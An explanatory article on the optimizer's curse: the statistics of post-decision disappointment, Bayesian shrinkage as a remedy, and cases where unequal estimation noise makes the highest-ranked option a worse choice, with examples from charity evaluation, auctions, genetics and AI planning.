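# Is the optimizer's curse a correctable bias or a deep obstacle for advanced planners?

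## What is the optimizer's curse?

The optimizer's curse is a statistical effect that arises when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates contain no systematic error. The effect can appear wherever people or machines choose by ranking, such as when a charity evaluator compares programmes or a planning algorithm compares sequences of actions.

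Researchers agree on the mathematics of the optimizer's curse but disagree about how serious a problem it is. Some hold that an agent with a good grasp of its own errors can remove the bias by discounting its estimates. Others reply that the discount fails if the agent does not know how large its errors are, or if its search tends to turn up the options it has misjudged. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), sees merit in both positions, noting that the correction works almost perfectly in a simulation whose author knows the size of the errors, but that charity evaluators rarely have that knowledge.

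### The setting

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Their decision-maker faces n options. Each option i has a true value μ(i), which is the value that a complete, error-free analysis would assign to it. Nobody can afford such an analysis. A company, for example, might pay consultants $50,000 to study its options when the full calculation would cost millions. The decision-maker therefore has only a noisy estimate V(i) of each true value, and chooses the option with the highest estimate.

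A true value in this sense is already an average over luck, so an oil company may value a drilling site correctly and still hit a dry well. Over many decisions, good and bad luck cancel out, leaving the gap between estimates and true values. The disappointment is the chosen option's estimated value minus its true value, and a negative figure means a pleasant surprise.

Smith and Winkler assume that the estimates are unbiased. This means that if an analyst could repeat the study of one option many times with fresh data, the estimates would average out to the option's true value, whatever that value is. In symbols, E[V(i) | μ(1), …, μ(n)] = μ(i) for every i. An option that the decision-maker names in advance will therefore not disappoint on average. This does not extend to whichever option scores highest, because the errors help determine which option that is. An option is more likely to come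 first if its value is overestimated than if it is underestimated.

### Why expected disappointment is never negative

The proof takes a few lines and compares the chosen option with the one that is truly best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out as follows. Let c be the chosen option and b the option with the highest true value. Then

V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(c) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

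The first inequality holds because b is the best option, so μ(b) is at least as large as μ(c), and subtracting a larger number leaves less. The second holds because c had the highest estimate, so V(c) is at least as large as V(b). When we average over all the errors the analysis might have made, the right-hand side is zero, because b is a fixed option and its estimate is unbiased. The left-hand side is the disappointment, so its average is at least zero.

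The argument does not require normal distributions, independent errors or errors of equal size. It requires the best option's estimate to be unbiased, but not the others. *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) adds that the expected disappointment is strictly positive whenever there is a chance of choosing a wrong option. If two options tie for the best true value, neither is a wrong choice, but the expected disappointment is still positive. In that case it comes from the second inequality, because the higher of two noisy estimates is, on average, higher than the estimate of either option picked in advance.

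### How large the effect is

The proof establishes the direction of the bias but not its size. To find the size, Smith and Winkler consider a simple case in which all options have the same true value and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. Choosing the highest estimate is then the same as taking the largest of n random draws. The highest estimate is below a given level only if all n estimates are, so if a single estimate has probability F of being below that level, the highest has probability F to the power n. Each estimate has an even chance of being too high, so with three options the chance that the highest estimate is too high is 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%. With ten options, it is 99.9%.

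With two options, the expected disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations of the estimation error. It rises to 0.85 with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten, and Vilkkumaa and Liesiö give 1.74 for fifteen. If a company has ten equally good projects and a typical error of $10 million in valuing each, it should expect the winner to fall about $15 million short of its estimate.

The growth slows quickly. For large n the expected disappointment approaches √(2 ln n) standard deviations, where ln is the natural logarithm, and it never exceeds this. To derive the upper bound, let M be the largest of the n errors, measured in standard deviations, and let t be any positive number. By Jensen's inequality, e raised to the power t·E[M] is at most the average of e raised to the power tM. That average is at most the sum of the same averages for the n separate errors, which for normal errors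 is n·exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln n)/t + t/2. The right-hand side reaches its minimum, √(2 ln n), at t = √(2 ln n). The formula is rough for small n. It gives 2.15 for ten options, against an actual 1.54, and 5.26 for a million options, against roughly 4.86. An agent that considers a million equal options instead of ten multiplies its expected disappointment by only about three. This slow growth depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare.

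Equal true values are also a special case, and in Smith and Winkler's view the worst one. They also consider three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, where Δ is the separation between neighbouring options. As Δ grows, the best option is chosen more often, and once it is chosen almost always, its unbiased estimate causes hardly any disappointment. The 2006 paper describes this pattern correctly, but its figures are much too low. Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the mistake to the simulation model and published corrected figures. At a separation of 1.0, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. Ben-Haim's 2019 lecture notes still reproduce the old table.

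In *Valuing Winners*, a study of how firms pick the winning version in a randomized experiment, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) split the disappointment into two parts. The first, which we can call the overshoot, is the winning estimate minus the true value of the best available option. The second, the regret, is the true value of the best available option minus that of the chosen one. They add up to the disappointment because the true value of the best option, μ(b), cancels out. Smith and Winkler do not say exactly what went wrong in their simulation, but the old, erroneous values match the overshoot, as if the program had subtracted the true value of the best option instead of that of the chosen one. On this reading, subtracting the old values from the new ones gives the regret.

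| Separation Δ | Chance of choosing the best option | Overshoot | Regret | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| 1.6 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

When all options are equally good, disappointment is at its highest, 0.85, and regret is zero, since no choice could have been better. Regret peaks at intermediate separations, where the options differ enough for a mistake to matter but little enough for mistakes to be common. Disappointment can therefore be high without any regret, and whether the estimate was too high is a separate question from whether the choice itself gets worse. Ben-Haim uses "regret" for the gap between estimate and true value, while Berman and colleagues use it for the loss from not having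 picked the best option, its usual meaning in decision theory.

In practice, the true values are unevenly spaced. A simulation by titotal has 30 charitable programmes whose true effects vary with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the estimate for the top-ranked programme was typically about 50 lives too high, or around 25%.

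### Errors that options share

All these figures assume that the errors in different estimates are unrelated, which is often false. A company comparing several ways to develop the same oil field will use one estimate of the oil in place for all of them, and if that estimate is too high, every plan will look too good.

Shared errors of this kind weaken the curse. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two options of equal true value, each of which the analysis is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is high 75% of the time, and the decision-maker picks a high one. Both estimates are low the other 25% of the time, so the average disappointment is half the fixed amount. If the errors always coincide, both estimates are high half the time and low the other half, so the average disappointment is zero. If the errors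 are always opposite, one estimate is always high, so the disappointment always equals the full amount.

The same reasoning works for normal errors. One can split each error into a part common to all options and a part specific to the option. The common part moves all estimates together, so it does not affect which option wins, and it averages out to zero. Only the specific part contributes to the curse. If any two errors have a correlation of ρ, where ρ is not negative, the specific part has √(1 − ρ) times the standard deviation of the whole error, and with equal true values the expected disappointment falls in the same proportion. For three options and a correlation of 0.75, it drops from 0.85 to 0.42. The common error remains, so the oil company may still be badly wrong about its field in any single case, but its method of choosing does not push that error in a particular direction.

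Vilkkumaa and Liesiö point out that correlation between the true values has the opposite effect. Options whose true values rise and fall together tend to have similar values, so noise determines more of the ranking.

### The winner's curse and other relatives

Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described a close relative of the optimizer's curse in 1971, before the curse had its name. They had noticed that companies were earning surprisingly little on drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) explains their reasoning. Several companies bid for a tract of land that is worth the same to all of them. Their experts' estimates are correct on average but vary widely, and the company with the most optimistic experts tends to bid the most, so the winner has probably overestimated the tract's value. Thaler distinguishes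 two versions of the winner's curse. In one, the winner pays more than the tract is worth and loses money. In the milder one, the tract is worth less than the winner estimated, which is disappointment in the sense used above.

Thaler also reports an experiment by Bazerman and Samuelson, who auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students in 48 auctions. Each jar was worth $8. The students guessed too low, at $5.13 on average, which should have protected them from overpaying. The average winning bid was still $10.01, a loss of about $2.

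The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse share their mathematics but differ in who does the selecting. In an auction, rival bidders each estimate the value of the same object and see only their own estimate. Smith and Winkler's decision-maker has estimates for many objects and can see them all, which makes a correction easier in principle. Harrison and March had already described the disappointment that follows this second kind of selection in a 1984 study of managers' decisions, calling it "postdecision surprise". Many authors now use "winner's curse" for both. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) uses the term this way in a survey of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions. All but two of those papers measured the gains with a predictive model, a method that the survey's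 authors show is exposed to the bias.

Auctions in which the lowest bid wins provide some of the best field evidence on the curse from the buyer's side. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö examined 5,610 road contracts that California's transport department awarded between 2000 and 2014, with an average of about six bids each. The winning bids totaled $24.88 billion and the final payments $27.65 billion, an overrun of $2.77 billion. People usually blame such overruns on optimistic or dishonest forecasts. To separate that bias from the effect of selection, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö looked at the 131 contracts with a single bidder, where there was no selection among bids. They inferred from these that a typical bid had to be raised by 2.7% to remove its systematic bias. That bias accounted for about 24% of the overrun, and selection for about 67%.

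The 95% interval for the share due to selection is wide, from 49% to 82%. The model also treats bidders' errors as independent, but they are probably correlated because all bidders on a contract price the same list of estimated quantities. The real share due to selection may therefore be lower.

### What the agent knows

The proof above takes the true values as fixed and averages over possible errors. An agent making a decision, however, knows the estimates but not the true values. To infer the true values from the estimates, it needs a prior, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible true values before seeing the estimates. A suitable prior for titotal's simulation would give most programmes a low number of lives saved and treat one that saves 300 per million dollars as very rare. The agent's probabilities after taking the estimates into account are its posterior.

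Predictions are calibrated over a stated set of cases if they match what happens on average in those cases. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. The set of cases matters for the optimizer's curse. In the example with three equal options, the estimates match the true values on average over all the options the agent evaluates, but are on average 0.85 standard deviations too high over the options it picks. Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism", is to choose by the posterior mean instead of the raw estimate.

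## Why would a calibrated agent have nothing left to correct?

If an agent's probabilities are accurate and it chooses the option with the highest posterior mean, its expected disappointment is exactly zero, however many options it has searched. The case that the optimizer's curse is correctable rests mainly on this result.

The agent in this argument starts with a prior over the options' true values and an error model, which is a set of assumptions about how large its estimation errors are and which options they affect. Together these give a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of true values and estimates. The agent can then use Bayes' rule to calculate each option's posterior mean from all its estimates.

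### The zero-disappointment theorem

Let V be the full list of estimates, let m(i) be the posterior mean of option i, which is E[μ(i) | V], and let c be the option the agent chooses, the one with the highest posterior mean. The proof, which *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) sets out line by line, is short:

E[m(c) − μ(c)] = E[ E[m(c) − μ(c) | V] ]

= E[ m(c) − E[μ(c) | V] ]

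= E[ m(c) − m(c) ] = 0.

The first line averages in two steps, first over the possible true values given a particular list of estimates, and then over all the lists the agent might have received. The second line holds because the list determines which option the agent chooses and that option's posterior mean, so only the true value is still uncertain. The third line follows from the definition of m.

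The second step is the crucial one. The agent's choice depends only on the estimates, which the posterior already takes into account, so learning that option c came first gives the agent no new information. The proof does not depend on the number of options, and it requires no assumption about normal distributions or independent errors. An agent that picked the option with the second-highest estimate, or the lowest, would also have an expected disappointment of zero, as long as it chose on the basis of the estimates alone.

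### Two meanings of "unbiased"

This is consistent with the earlier proof that unbiased estimates lead to disappointment, because the two proofs use different averages. Smith and Winkler call the issue "proper conditioning". A raw estimate is unbiased given the true value, whereas a posterior mean is unbiased given the estimates, which means that across all cases where the agent received the same estimates, the true values average out to the posterior mean. The agent has to decide from its estimates, so only the second property is useful to it.

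For normal distributions, the posterior mean has a simple formula. Suppose that the true values have a mean of a and a standard deviation of τ, that the errors have a standard deviation of σ, and that all of them are independent. An option with an estimate of V then has a posterior mean of

a + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (V − a).

The agent applies shrinkage, which moves each estimate toward the prior mean and moves noisier estimates further. If τ and σ are equal, the estimate moves exactly halfway to the prior mean.

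Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner’s Curse and the Need to Shrink*, point out a symmetry between raw estimates and posterior means. Suppose the prior mean is 0 and τ and σ are both 1. Among options with a true value of 2, the raw estimates average 2 and the posterior means average only 1, so someone who knew the true values would conclude that the agent undervalues its best options. Among options with a raw estimate of 2, however, the true values average 1, which equals the posterior mean, so the raw estimate is too high on average. An agent that selects options for their high estimates is drawing from this second group.

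Van Zwet and Cator study medical research, where results tend to receive attention only if they are statistically significant. They prove that raw estimates exaggerate the size of effects that pass this filter, and that the exaggeration grows as the filter becomes stricter. With shrinkage, the bias in the size of the effects disappears as the filter becomes stricter, though they add that this depends on having the right prior.

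### Ten options, and a million

Suppose an agent has ten options whose true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that its errors also have a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is the sum of a true value and an error, so the estimates have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The top estimate is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 2.18. Because half the variance comes from error, the agent halves this estimate and expects 1.09. The true value of the top option also averages 1.09, so the agent is not disappointed on average. If it had believed the raw estimate, it would have been disappointed by an average of 1.09.

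With a million options instead of ten, the top estimate averages about 6.88. The agent again halves it, and the true value of the winner averages 3.44. The discount grows from 1.09 to 3.44 even though the agent never counts its options. Shrinkage removes a fixed proportion of the estimate, so it removes more when a wider search produces a higher top estimate. An agent that subtracted a further penalty for search size would correct the same error twice, and its choices would turn out better than it expected.

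*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) illustrates this with a simulation of drug trials. Each of the 1,000 runs had ten treatments, and the noise had four times the variance of the true effects, so under the formula the agent should keep one fifth of each estimate. Senn picked a treatment at random in half of the runs and the one with the highest estimate in the other half. He then measured how much the true effect rose, on average, with each additional unit of estimated effect. It rose by 0.19 for the random treatments and 0.20 for the winners, a difference he puts down to chance. A given estimate therefore meant the same thing in both groups, even though the winners had higher estimates.

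If the agent's prior is very wide, shrinkage hardly changes the estimates, and choosing by posterior mean is almost the same as choosing by raw estimate. Choosing by posterior mean can still avoid disappointment because, if the true values really are that widely spread, raw estimates cause little disappointment either. The table shows this for ten options and errors with a standard deviation of 1.

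| Standard deviation of true values | Share of the estimate the agent keeps | Average top estimate | Average true value of the winner | Disappointment with raw estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.54 | 0.00 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.72 | 0.34 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 90% | 4.87 | 4.38 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 99% | 15.46 | 15.31 | 0.15 |

The top row is Smith and Winkler's worst case, in which all options are equally good. An agent that knows this ignores its estimates. In the bottom row, the options differ so much that errors have little effect on which one the agent chooses.

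### Dawid's selection paradox

Many statisticians find it hard to accept that a Bayesian need not correct for having selected the best result. In classical statistics, a researcher who tests ten treatments and reports on the best one has to allow for having picked it. But as the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in *Selection Paradoxes of Bayesian Inference* (1994), a Bayesian who has taken all the data into account reaches the same posterior for a treatment whether she chose it in advance or because it did best. Dawid accepted the logic but objected to the priors that make this possible, which statisticians often choose for mathematical convenience.

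In a later essay, *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Senn (2013) explains that anyone who says true effects follow a normal distribution with a particular mean and spread is claiming to know a great deal. Senn drew samples of true effects from a normal distribution to see how many it takes to recover its shape. Samples of 10 and 100 gave a poor picture, and 1,000 only a fair one. An agent with a fully specified prior is therefore like someone who has already seen the true effects of thousands of treatments. The nine losing treatments add almost nothing to that knowledge, so it makes no difference that the winner came first among ten.

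Senn also gives a case in which a Bayesian does have to allow for the selection. A researcher measures one treatment 200 times, splits the measurements at random into ten batches of 20, and reports only the batch with the highest average. Suppose the treatment's true effect is 0, the error in each batch average has a standard deviation of 1, and the prior is the same as in the ten-option example. The best batch then averages 1.54, and shrinking that by half leaves 0.77, which is still far too high. This does not contradict the theorem, because the agent has not used all its data. If it pooled all ten batches, its estimate would be close to 0.

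The same distinction appears in later papers. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, argues that selection can affect Bayesian inference, and cites an example by Mandel and Rinott, who estimate the probability of success in an experiment they see only if it has at least two successes. This filter changes the estimate if all the experiments share one probability, but not if each has its own, drawn afresh from the prior. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe the equivalent at a technology company. A team needs to adjust for selection if it tests one product change many times and estimates the effect only from the tests that went well, but not if it tests many different changes and launches the best.

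Even with different options, an agent can go wrong if it considers only the top estimate. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, consider ten treatments whose true effects are correlated, so if one is good, the others probably are too. Half of the variance in the true effects is common to the whole group, and the noise has four times the variance of the effects. A typical top estimate in this setting is 3.25. An agent that considers this estimate alone keeps a fifth of it and expects 0.65. If it also accounts for the other nine estimates being lower, it should expect 0.40, because the lower estimates are evidence that the group as a whole is less good than the top one suggests. An agent that conditions on all ten estimates reaches 0.40 on average and needs no separate correction for selection.

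An agent that has seen every estimate, and has a joint distribution describing how they are related, has already made the adjustment, so the case for a penalty is strongest where an agent has lost or ignored part of its evidence. According to *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020), most Bayesians held until recently that selection requires no change to their method. But Dawid's worry, raised in a reply to Senn's 2013 essay, still stands: when researchers pick what to study by optimizing over the data, the choice of prior can matter far more than usual.

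### Learning the prior from the options

An agent rarely knows in advance how widely the true values of its options vary. In a hierarchical model, the agent puts priors on the mean and spread of those values and learns about both from the options it is evaluating. Smith and Winkler recommend such a model for the optimizer's curse.

In the normal case, the variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. If an agent knows that its errors have a variance of 1, and finds that its estimates for several hundred options have a variance of 2, it can infer that the true values have a variance of about 1 and keep half of each estimate. If the estimates have a variance of only 1.1, almost all the differences between options are noise, and the agent should keep just 9%. The agent must learn the variance of its errors from another source, such as repeated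 measurements of the same option, because the estimates show only the sum of the two variances.

In a hierarchical model, the other options can lower or raise the winner's expected value. Senn's 2008 paper gives an example with a group of chemically similar drugs. The prior mean is 0, and the errors have half the variance of the true effects. One drug has an estimate of 3, and the others' estimates average 1. Considered alone, the first drug would have a posterior mean of 2. If it is one of ten and only a quarter of the variance in true effects lies within the group, Senn's formula gives 1.73, because the drugs are much alike and the high result is more likely to be an error. If three quarters of the variance lies within the group, the formula gives 2.12. The agent then learns mainly from the other nine that the group is better than it first assumed, and this raises the winner's expected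 value, which a penalty based only on the number of options could never do.

Genetics offers a large-scale application. Researchers look for links between a trait and a vast number of SNPs, which are places in the genome where people differ by a single letter. The strongest links in the first study often turn out much weaker in follow-up samples. Because there are so many SNPs, researchers can correct the estimates without assuming any particular prior. They use a formula by the statistician Maurice Tweedie, which Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, examines as a remedy for selection bias. Let z be an estimate divided by the standard deviation of its error, let μ now be the true effect on the same scale, and let p(z) be the density of such estimates across all SNPs. If the errors are normal, then

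E[μ | z] = z + (d/dz) log p(z).

The correction is the slope of the logarithm of the density. In the far right tail, high estimates are much rarer than slightly lower ones, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the estimate. In the ten-option example, the estimates have a variance of 2, so the slope is −z/2 and the formula again gives z/2. The formula does not include the prior because the density of the estimates already contains all the information about the prior that the agent needs.

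*Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes how geneticists apply the formula. They sort the values of z into intervals of equal width, count how many fall into each, and estimate the density from the counts. The review contrasts this with an older method that corrects each SNP for having passed the significance threshold but ignores the other SNPs. The formula works least well in the far tail, where the winners are, because few other SNPs fall there and the slope is hard to estimate.

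Mudd and colleagues tested shrinkage against real outcomes, using 167 experiments that Meta had run twice. They compared three ways of predicting the second result from the first. The average error, in thousandths, was 1.280 for raw estimates, 1.121 for a model that shrinks all experiments with the same prior variance, and 1.012 for a hierarchical model that lets this variance differ between experiments. The hierarchical model's error was 21% lower than that of the raw estimates. This is good evidence that shrinkage improves predictions, but weaker evidence about disappointment, because the figures measure the size of the errors and not whether the best-looking experiments still fell short of their predictions.

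### Muehlhauser's version and an objection to it

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) brought the remedy to a wider audience. Muehlhauser imagines that Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, receives a complex analysis concluding that a programme to reduce existential risk from AI has an astronomically high expected value. Karnofsky is sceptical. Muehlhauser argues that some scepticism is justified, and that Karnofsky can use Bayes' rule to work out how much. He should treat the result as uncertain evidence and combine it with a prior. Muehlhauser calls this solution "rather straightforward". Roger Dearnaley, who also writes about AI, has since argued that capable agents will apply it of their own accord.

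One reader objected that the adjustment produces a new set of estimates with the same problem. The theorem rules this out, because the true values average 1.09 across all the cases in which the agent's posterior mean is 1.09. A second correction based on the same evidence should therefore change nothing. An agent that halved its figure again, to 0.54, would be treating a posterior mean as a raw estimate. Another reader asked whether the whole post amounted to a warning against using unbiased estimates as if they were posterior means, which it does for an agent with the right joint distribution.

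### The exact condition

The expectation in the theorem is an average over the agent's own joint distribution of values and errors. The theorem holds for every such distribution, however absurd, so an agent with a poor prior or error model will also expect zero disappointment, and may be wrong. For the actual average disappointment to be zero, the agent has to be calibrated over the options it picks, not just over all those it evaluates. Across the cases in which it assigns its chosen option a given posterior mean, the true values must average to that mean. A joint distribution that matches the real frequencies of values and errors guarantees this for any number of options and any choice rule based on the estimates.

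## Does an inflated estimate lead to a worse choice?

An inflated estimate does not in itself make a choice worse. If all of an agent's estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is usually still the best bet, even though it will probably turn out worse than estimated. If some estimates are much noisier than others, an agent that picks the highest one without adjusting for noise can do worse than one that picks at random.

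### An objection to worrying about disappointment

In *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, Gordon Worley (2019) argued that most proposals for giving AI human values will fail if the AI optimizes hard enough. He combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One reader accepted the part about Goodhart's law but did not see why the optimizer's curse mattered. An AI might expect "a super duper Utopia" and deliver "a mere Utopia", but the reader saw nothing to complain about if no other choice would have turned out better. In that case, the outcome falls far short of the estimate, but the AI has still made the best available choice.

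The reader then imagined an AI that can tell which of two options is better but not how good either one is. It expects no particular outcome, so it cannot be disappointed. Yet it would buy the same stocks and give the same advice as an ordinary AI with the same information, and the reader would have no strong preference between the two AIs. A defender of the post replied that an agent's estimates are its only way to tell which option is best, so errors in them affect the choice as well as the expectation. That is true, but it means that the disappointment is only a symptom of the errors, which are the real problem.

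Another reader went further, claiming that an optimizer will be disappointed but will still get better results on average than people who optimize less. The reader admitted to making some assumptions about the errors without being sure which ones. The most important is that the estimates are about equally noisy.

### Equal noise leaves the ranking alone

If the prior and the noise are normally distributed and the same for every option, shrinkage moves each estimate toward the prior mean by the same proportion. Ranking the options by posterior mean therefore gives the same order as ranking them by estimate.

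This works even if the prior is not normal, as long as the errors are. Differentiating Tweedie's formula for the posterior mean with respect to the estimate gives the posterior variance of the true value divided by the error variance. A variance cannot be negative, so the posterior mean never falls as the estimate rises.

In the earlier example with ten options and equal spreads of true values and errors, shrinkage removes the expected disappointment but doesn't change which option the agent picks. The best option is worth 1.54 on average and the chosen one 1.09, so the average regret is 0.45 with or without shrinkage. The agent already picks the option with the highest posterior mean, so no other rule based on the same estimates would do better on average, and only better information could reduce the regret.

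Regret can also rise while choices improve. When the agent has a million options instead of ten, its average regret grows from 0.45 to 1.42, but the average true value of the option it chooses more than triples. Regret grows because the value of the best option rises by even more.

Titotal's simulation of 30 charitable programmes also has equal noise and follows the same pattern. Despite its inflated estimate, the top-ranked programme was the best one in a narrow majority of runs and among the top three in most of the others. By the formulas above, picking it saves on average about 22 fewer lives per million dollars than picking the best programme, which saves about 204. An evaluator in this position should fund the top-ranked programme but expect it to save fewer lives than estimated.

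### When the agent needs to know how good the winner is

In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) also writes that the problem is an over-optimistic valuation, not a bad decision. He illustrates this with a decision tree in which an agent learns which of several situations it is in and then chooses between two options. In each situation, picking the option with the higher estimate may be the best the agent can do. But if the agent averages the winning estimates to value the whole tree, the result will be too high. With two equally good options in every situation, the excess is 0.56 times the standard deviation of the error. Averaging over a thousand situations does not reduce it, because the errors in the winning estimates tend to be upward.

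An inflated estimate can still cause a bad decision when the agent compares the top-ranked option with something outside the ranking. Suppose the agent with ten options could instead take a sure payment of 1.5. A typical top estimate is 2.18. An agent that took this estimate at face value would reject the payment for an option worth 1.09 on average. It should reject the payment only if the top estimate is above 3. The sure payment is in effect an option with no noise, so the agent is comparing options with unequal noise.

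### Unequal noise can reverse the ranking

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of $100.

The highest estimate among the five good actions averages about $12, and the highest among the five bad ones about $96. A good action wins only if all five bad estimates fall below roughly $12. Each has about a 63% chance of falling that low, so all five do only about 10% of the time. An agent that picks the highest estimate without correcting it therefore picks a bad action about 90% of the time. It earns about −$17 on average, while an agent that picked at random would earn −$5. The average disappointment is about $116, of which $27 is regret.

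The number of options matters here in a way it does not when noise is equal. With only one action of each kind, the agent would pick the bad one 38% of the time and earn about −$1.50 on average, which is still better than picking at random. With fifty of each kind, it would almost always pick a bad one. So the claim that optimizers always beat people who optimize less is false for an agent that ignores differences in noise. The AI that only compares options is no safer, since it can still rank a bad action first, even though it is never disappointed.

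Shrinking each estimate toward the prior mean corrects the choice. Suppose the agent knows the noise levels and uses a normal prior with the same mean (−5) and standard deviation (15) as the ten true values. It then keeps 225/(225 + 10,000), or 2.2%, of the distance between a bad action's estimate and the prior mean, and 225/(225 + 4), or 98%, for a good action. An estimate of $96 for a bad action shrinks to about −$3, while an estimate of $12 for a good action hardly changes. A bad action would need an estimate of nearly $770 to be chosen, almost eight noise standard deviations above its true value.

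The agent in this example will still be slightly disappointed. It expects about $12 and gets $10 because its prior is a bell curve, while the real values form two clusters. So an imperfect prior can fix the choice without fully correcting the estimate, although the agent must know which of its estimates are noisy.

In the comments under a short post by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, one participant argued that agents commonly have more robust evidence about some options than about others, and that the curse most inflates the estimates with the weakest evidence. A correct Bayesian treatment therefore pushes the agent toward options with robust evidence. The participant added that people who cited the curse had rarely made this argument.

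Shrinkage moves noisy estimates further toward the prior mean than precise ones, so it favors noisy options when the estimates are below that mean. With the prior from Yudkowsky's example, a noisy estimate of −$60 shrinks to about −$6, and a precise estimate of −$15 stays at about −$15. If these were the only two options, the agent should take the noisy one. In a large set of options, the top estimates are nearly always above the prior mean, so shrinkage usually moves the noisy ones down the ranking.

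### Grounded and speculative charities

In Yudkowsky's example, the noisy actions are also the worse ones. A second simulation by titotal removes that link. It has 15 "grounded" programmes, whose errors have a standard deviation of 50 lives saved per million dollars, and 15 "speculative" ones, whose errors have a standard deviation of 200. The true values of both kinds come from the same distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100.

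An evaluator who followed the raw estimates chose a speculative programme 93% of the time, and this was usually a mistake. By the normal formulas, the best-looking speculative programme has an average estimate of 388 but an average true value of 78, while the best-looking grounded one has an average estimate of 194 and an average true value of 155. An evaluator who ignored the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives as one who followed the raw estimates.

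Shrinkage multiplies a grounded estimate by 0.8 and a speculative one by 0.2, so a speculative programme needs an original estimate four times as high to rank equally. With this adjustment, the evaluator chose a grounded programme in about 90% of runs and made the right choice between the two kinds in about 75%. It also saved more lives than it would have by always funding the top grounded programme.

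Following the raw estimates still beat choosing at random, which would save no lives on average. If both kinds of option have the same prior, a high estimate is still some evidence that an option is good, though weak evidence if the estimate is very noisy. Unequal noise then removes much of the benefit of searching, but the search is harmful only if the noisy options are also worse on average, as in Yudkowsky's example.

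### When extreme estimates are a sign of unreliability

Titotal's evaluator can see which programmes are speculative, but an agent may not know which of its estimates are unreliable. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay about using such estimates to choose charities, pointed out that the curse can then lead to a worse choice as well as inflate the winner's estimate. The reader cited *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012), which studies how much performance reveals about ability. Its result implies that an agent can predictably choose the wrong option if the reliability of its assessments varies enough. The reader worried that this applies to comparisons between very different causes, since estimates of the value of AI safety research are far more uncertain than estimates of the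 short-term benefits of giving people cash.

Titotal's figures can illustrate the effect. Suppose the evaluator knows that half the programmes are speculative but doesn't know which ones. A high estimate is then evidence both that the programme is good and that the estimate is unreliable. Bayes' rule gives the following results.

| Estimate (lives saved per $1 million) | Chance that the programme is speculative | Average true value |
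|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 56 |
| 150 | 50% | 75 |
| 225 | 70% | 86 |
| 350 | 95% | 80 |
| 500 | 99.9% | 100 |

A programme with an estimate of 350 is worth less on average than one with an estimate of 225. Between these two figures, average value falls as the estimate rises, because the growing suspicion that the estimate is unreliable outweighs the higher score. Above about 350, the evaluator is already almost certain that the programme is speculative, so a higher estimate adds little suspicion and the average rises again.

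The reversal occurs even though the evaluator uses the same prior and error model for every programme. This does not contradict the earlier result on equal noise, which assumed normal errors. A mixture of small and large errors produces more extreme values than a normal distribution with the same spread. With heavy-tailed errors, the highest estimates can provide almost no information about the programmes' true value.

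Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found a related paradox in repeated selection. As weaker performers drop out, the average skill of the survivors may rise at first and later fall. Their model produces this decline without assuming that less skilled people take greater risks.

### A bound on expected regret

The examples show that regret can be large, but under some conditions it has an upper limit. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives such a limit for robots that plan with a world model, a learned model that predicts the outcome of a sequence of actions. The paper states the limit in terms of costs, but it applies equally well to values.

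Let e(i) = V(i) − μ(i) be the error in the estimate of option i. As before, c is the chosen option and b the truly best one. Since c has the highest estimate, μ(c) + e(c) ≥ μ(b) + e(b), and therefore

μ(b) − μ(c) ≤ e(c) − e(b).

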